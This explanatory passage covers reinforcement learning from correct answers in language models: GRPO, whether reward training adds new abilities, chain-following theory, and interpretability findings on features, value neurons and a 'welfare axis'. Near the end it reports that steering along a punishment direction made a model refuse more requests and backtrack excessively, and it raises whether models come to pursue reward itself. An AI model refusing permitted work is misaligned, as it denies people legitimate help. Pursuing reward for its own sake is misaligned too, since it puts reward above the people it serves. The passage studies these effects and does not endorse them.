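Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a program can check the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this training with training on human preferences, where a separate model learns which responses people prefer. With checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it. Each token is an action, so a model may take thousands of actions before it receives a single reward, and that reward carries no information about the reasoning.

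A critic for a language model is usually another network of similar size, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. A popular alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline.

Suppose the model is asked how much 12 pens cost if three cost £2, and its four answers are £8, £24, £6 and £18. Only £8 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the right answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

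If three of the four answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.25 before the division, and the wrong one −0.75. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers are correct. If the four answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question 10% of the time gets all four answers wrong in 66% of groups.

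Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, but, as in Anderson's pole balancer, less likely choices change more. A language model calculates each token's probability from a score. If a token had probability p and the answer's advantage is A, one update changes that token's score in proportion to

A(1 − p)

With an advantage of 0.75, a sampled token with a probability of 0.99 gets a gradient of 0.0075 on its logit, while one with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.525. The model therefore learns mostly at points where it could easily have written something else.

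GRPO has no other way to assign credit over time, so training also reinforces any false starts in an answer that ends up correct. Training the RL perceptron likewise reinforced wrong decisions when the reward allowed some mistakes.

### Were the reasoning habits already there?

In January 2025, DeepSeek described a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek had rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a simple format, without first showing it worked solutions. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and began to check its work and try other approaches. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such habits as arising spontaneously, without anyone programming them.

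The concepts a model uses after reward training may have come from the text it read earlier. Researchers can investigate this by giving the model from before reward training, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on one attempt, but has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64.

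Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, review the dispute over whether reward training gives models new abilities. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their reward-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. Other researchers found checking and backtracking in base models, and Constantin Venhoff and colleagues concluded that training mainly teaches a model when to use these skills. However, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

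A high pass@k does not always indicate hidden ability. Answers in the AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Even if the base model reaches a solution by reasoning once in 200 attempts, people can disagree about whether it already had the skill.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared individual tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model generate new answers, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's.

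The borrowed tokens made up only about 4% of the text, but they raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Changing only the base model's first word to "Alright", which the trained model always used, recovered 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens contributed more. The trained model used "Wait" 19 times as often as the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later tokens.

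This is good evidence that the base model can carry out most of the steps of a solution once something else makes certain choices. It doesn't show that those choices require little knowledge, because four per cent of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and the trained model chose each one with all the preceding text as input.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that reward adds information the base model's own preferences lack. If training only made the base model favor the answers it already considered likely more strongly, raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power would have the same effect without any reward. An answer twice as likely as another would become 16 times as likely. The team approximated this by repeatedly revising parts of an answer. It helped a little on an easier test but gave no consistent gain on AIME problems, partly because the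 method got stuck in repetition more often.

The evidence is also divided on whether reward can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) first trained a model on examples, then rewarded it for solving problems with three to five linked parts. Reward helped if the examples had included problems with two linked parts, but did not help at all if they had covered only the separate skills. The paper notes that this result is in tension with an earlier study, in which reward did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

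*TimeThink* (2026) supports the earlier study. It trained a model to answer questions about data that change over time, such as sensor readings. Reward raised the score by 0.18 on a type of question that combined skills and was not demonstrated in the examples, but by only 0.10 on the separate skills. This suggests the model learned something about combining the skills.

### How reward teaches a transformer to follow a chain

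In a large language model, the effects of reward are hard to separate from those of earlier training. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified, single-layer transformer small enough to analyse mathematically. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

The input describes two chains of n numbered points each, such as 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4. In this example, the network receives the six links in any order, followed by a starting point, such as 7. It then writes one point after another until it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if this last point is the end of the chain that contains the starting point (5 in this example), and 0 otherwise. The earlier points it writes don't affect the reward.

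Ran-Milo and colleagues first proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't reliably give the answer immediately if the chains are long enough. Each layer processes the whole input in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations the network can perform one after another. Following a chain seems to require more of these sequential operations as the chain gets longer. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about which problems shallow circuits can solve. It also shows that writing any fixed number of intermediate points before answering isn't enough.

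A single layer is enough if the network can write one point for every link. It uses attention, which gives each item in the input a number that determines how much the item influences the next output. In the analysis, these numbers depend only on how a link relates to the current point:

- α if the link starts at the current point
- β if it ends there
- γ if it doesn't touch the current point

Each link adds its number to the scores of the two points it joins. With the network at 7, point 1 scores α from the link 7→1 plus γ from 1→5. Point 3 scores β, points 2 and 6 score 2γ each, and points 4, 5 and 8 score γ each. The network can't choose 7 again.

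If α is 3, β is 1 and γ is 0.5, these scores give point 1 a probability of 72%. Raising α to 6 increases that to 98%. A network with a large α follows the chain one link at a time, and the same rule works at every point.

A network can earn the reward without going straight along the chain. For example, a network that usually steps backward, occasionally steps forward, and almost never changes chains would wander for a long time but nearly always finish at the right end. The reward does not penalise this wandering, so any preference for the direct route has to come from how training changes the weights.

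To see how that happens, suppose that each step moves forward with probability f and otherwise jumps to a distant point. After a jump, the network is equally likely to finish at either end. From a starting point k steps from the end, the network follows the whole chain with probability fᵏ, so its expected reward is

fᵏ + ½(1 − fᵏ) = ½ + ½fᵏ

Training depends on how fast this rises with f, which is ½kfᵏ⁻¹. The table shows this slope for networks that move forward 60% and 90% of the time.

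| Steps to the end | Slope when f is 0.6 | Slope when f is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 0.0000000003 | 0.14 |

At first, only the short problems produce a noticeable push towards moving forward. Once they have raised f to 0.9, a 20-step problem produces a stronger push than a two-step one.

This simplified version leaves out backward steps, but the full theorems have the same pattern. If a fixed share of training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the network learns to step forward almost every time, and the training time needed grows at most in proportion to n². It then also solves problems that start further from the end than any it trained on. If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

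The theorem for successful learning assumes that the network already steps forward somewhat more often than backward. In this model, reward strengthens that slight tendency until it becomes a reliable method. The theorem also fixes the part of the layer that connects each link to its two points, so the network learns only which links to attend to. In experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained both parts of the layer from small random weights and found the same overall behaviour.

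They then tested the prediction about easy problems on two larger models, using sets of equations in which some variables depend on others. Problems that required more reasoning had higher difficulty levels. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had ordinary language training, and the other had trained on worked solutions to easier versions of the same task. The table shows their accuracy on the hardest problems.

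| Model | Levels used in reward training | Accuracy on hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Trained on worked solutions | 20 only | 43.2% |
| Trained on worked solutions | 1 to 20 | 84.8% |
| Trained on worked solutions | 1 to 17 | 78.7% |

Including easy problems helped even though the test contained none. Training on levels 1 to 10 also worked much better than training on level 15 itself. Easy problems still helped in another experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels the same, so variety alone does not explain the result. Training on very easy problems alone also failed, although the theorem allows every training problem to be easy.

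The trained Qwen model also seems to have learned an efficient method. In a version of the task with a single chain of dependent variables, the model traced the chain back from the variable in the question, then calculated the values in order, in 98 of 100 correct solutions. Another language model classified the solutions, and this result describes what the trained model wrote, not its internal features.

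### Comparing features before and after training

Researchers need to compare a large model's features before and after training to look for new concepts inside it. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the tokens on which it is most active.

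If researchers train one dictionary on the base model and another on the reward-trained model, feature 50 in the first has no connection to feature 50 in the second. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a single dictionary on activity from the base model and every version saved during reward training. They then kept the dictionary fixed and measured how active each feature was in each version.

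The main model studied was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of its layers represents a token with 1,536 numbers, and the dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. Training substantially changed only about ten features. The largest change in the last layer examined was more than four times the largest in an early layer. Features for paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and the marks around formulas became more active, while features for the objects and units in a problem became less active.

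The researchers rewarded a model only for a correct answer inside a special marker, so a model could fail by leaving out the marker. They therefore scored the answer and the format separately. They also made the features that training had strengthened more active in the base model, to test whether this had the same effect as training.

| Model | Right answer, any format | Marker used | Right answer in marker |
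|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Base with features strengthened | 33.3% | 60.0% | 19.2% |
| After reward training | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

Most of the apparent improvement came from the marker. The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance, so this shorter training may have added little or no mathematical ability. Du and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that rewards unrelated to correctness can raise accuracy. A model can't learn which reasoning is right from such rewards, so any improvement must come from something it could already do.

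When Du and colleagues trained their model for another 2,000 steps, its share of right answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They also examined 29 school-level problems for which a related model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, that model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts were right. Showing a base model a few worked examples raised its accuracy on school-level problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% achieved by reward training. The examples helped less on harder problems, where accuracy was 45.2% with them and 61.4% with reward training.

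Another group of features affected the arithmetic itself. Removing them from the trained model reduced its accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features had almost no effect. But activating them in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reward training. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote its answer, but faded while the base model wrote its own. Training may therefore have helped the model continue a calculation it could already start.

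This method could easily miss a new concept. The dictionary left about half the variation in the layer's activity unexplained, so a new feature could be in that half. The main measurements also came from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning.

Two other studies used crosscoders, dictionaries that give each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has length 3 in the trained model and 1 in the base model, the trained model's share is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a share close to 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the trained model.

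*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) used crosscoders to compare reward training with supervised training on the same data. In both cases, most features had a share of about 0.5. Supervised training quickly added many specialised features, while reward training made smaller changes that continued for longer. This difference may help explain why the reward-trained model kept or improved its other abilities. For example, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with reward training but fell to 51.8% with supervised training.

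The researchers then looked for features that were more active in the reward-trained model on questions that it got right and the base model got wrong. They kept those that met this condition on every task. Disabling these features harmed the trained model across tasks, and strengthening them improved the base model.

They interpret these features as controlling how well the model generalises, but some may only help it answer in the expected form. On a common-sense test with five choices per question, the base model scored 20.1%, no better than guessing, and the reward-trained model scored 50.5%. A base model that doesn't answer in the expected form could also score this low. The second model they studied scored 77.6% before reward training, which did not improve its score.

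*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had learned from reward to request outside tools, such as a search engine. Most of the paper's crosscoders had some features reserved for the trained model, some reserved for the base model, and the rest available to both. Strengthening one of the features reserved for the trained model raised the share of requests that named a correct tool by 65 percentage points in a test with 40 prompts.

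That increase came from strengthening the feature in a model that had already been trained with rewards, so it doesn't show that the feature could give the base model the skill. The dictionary's design also affected how many features seemed to be responsible. A crosscoder without reserved features needed 33 features to gain 70 points, but two of them were enough to gain 57.5. The most distinctive reserved features responded to the template of a tool request, not to a general idea of using tools.

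When Shportko and colleagues replaced the trained model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the share of correct tools rose from 19% to 50%, although a perfect reconstruction would have left the model's behaviour unchanged. When they penalised the reserved features, information about tools moved into the shared ones, so the boundary between old and new features depended partly on how they trained the dictionary.

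Training on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the training subject in how activations changed on the first few tokens of random text. A feature that appears only after training may therefore represent the subject or style of the training problems rather than the ability that earned the reward.

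### Units that predict success

GRPO doesn't train a critic, so it doesn't directly require the model to predict its reward. But Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou found in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model's activity contains such a prediction. They trained a probe on one layer's activity to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They then removed the inputs the probe relied on least. With less than 1% of the layer's units left, the probe still worked about as well, even before the model had started its answer. They call the remaining units value neurons.

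To test whether the model's accuracy depends on these units, the researchers set the activity of the top 1% in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on competition problems. They repeated this for four layers. The table compares the average results with those from setting the same number of other units to zero.

| Units removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
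| Units chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 65.8% |
| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units that a probe used to predict the next token | 76.4% |

Removing value neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing any of the others. In one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%. In another, accuracy on the competition problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, but scores on two tests of factual recall hardly changed.

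The comparison with factual recall is weaker evidence that these units are specifically about reward, because factual answers are much shorter. If removing the units spoiled 3% of steps, a one-step answer would fail 3% of the time and a 20-step solution 46% of the time. Xu and colleagues also caution that some of the value neurons may be units with unusually large activity, in which case removing them could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to reward.

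They also looked for units that track the temporal-difference error. They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer many times from the end of every paragraph. If 40% of the continuations that started before a paragraph were correct, and 90% of those that started after it, the error for that paragraph was 0.5, ignoring discounting. A small set of units could predict these errors, and the researchers call them dopamine neurons, after the dopamine signal in the brain. In their examples, the activation of one such unit peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

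These results don't show that training for correct answers produced either kind of unit. Value neurons also appeared in general-purpose models, including versions of Llama and Phi. Two models that different groups had trained with reward, starting from the same base model, had value neurons in similar positions more often than expected by chance. The simplest explanation is that both models inherited them from the base model, though similar training could also have strengthened the same units in each.

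Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, provide clearer evidence of what training can change. They found a direction in the activity of Qwen3-8B that varies with whether the model seems to be on the right track. They computed it from conversations in which the model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and a user replies with +1 or −1. The direction is the average activity just after the model had satisfied a rule it had worked out, minus the average just before.

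The direction also worked outside the guessing game. Activity along it was lower in mathematical solutions where the model changed course, and it fell just before the change. Increasing this activity made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack, and reducing it had the opposite effects.

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over others, using a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of tests before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When the researchers asked the trained models to use their preferred words as names in computer programs, the models also wrote fewer comments explaining their code. The training had linked an arbitrary word to an existing signal of confidence, and the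 link affected an unrelated task.

### A maze with a ruler for a reward

Language models already associate right answers in mathematics with good and wrong answers with bad, because they have read many texts in which people are pleased to be right. To avoid such associations, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained language models in a maze made of emoji chosen to carry no emotional difference. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index earned a punishment, and a receipt marked an ordinary square. In davidafrica's *functional-wellbeing*, a replication that uses the same maze, the rewards are 20 for the ruler, −10 for the card index and −0.1 for the receipt.

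After training, Han and colleagues recorded the model's activity when its move led to each kind of square. They found a reward direction by subtracting the average activity for the other two kinds from the average for ruler squares. They found a punishment direction in the same way for card-index squares. The two directions were almost opposite.

This way of subtracting favours that result. Even if the three kinds of square differed equally from each other, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite. The researchers therefore also tried subtracting only the average for receipts, which would give +0.5 if the differences were equal, and the directions still pointed opposite ways.

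The directions also had effects outside the maze. Steering with the punishment direction made a model describe itself more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and backtrack excessively. Steering with the reward direction had the opposite effects. On questions in mathematics and other subjects, the model's activity was further along the reward direction when its answer was right than when it was wrong, even among answers given with similar confidence.

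Before training in the maze, the model already used this direction to represent how well things were going. Training connected the ruler to one end and the card index to the other. Han and colleagues took the directions from the trained model and added them to a copy that had never seen the maze, and the copy's behaviour changed in the same ways. In that copy, activity along the directions did not distinguish rulers from card indexes.

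Several controls support this interpretation. The effects remained when the researchers swapped which emoji earned reward and punishment, so they did not come from a hidden preference for rulers. They also appeared in different model families and versions of the maze. Directions extracted in the same way had little connection with emotion before maze training, but clearly separated positive emotions from negative ones afterwards.

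Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis, meaning that models behave as if things were going well or badly for their goals. They do not claim that the models feel anything. Finding the axis also does not show whether a model comes to pursue reward for its own sake, since a signal of success can also guide a model that is only trying to reach the ruler.

The replication by davidafrica suggests that the connection forms as a model learns the task. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.15 after 100 training steps and −0.86 after 375. In a Llama model that never mastered the maze, it was 0.09. In a smaller Qwen model, it was −0.54, which is weaker evidence because equal differences would produce −0.5.

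Reward may not be necessary for the connection to form, since the effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training. Either method can teach a model that reaching the ruler counts as success, which may be enough to connect the ruler to a direction that already represents success.
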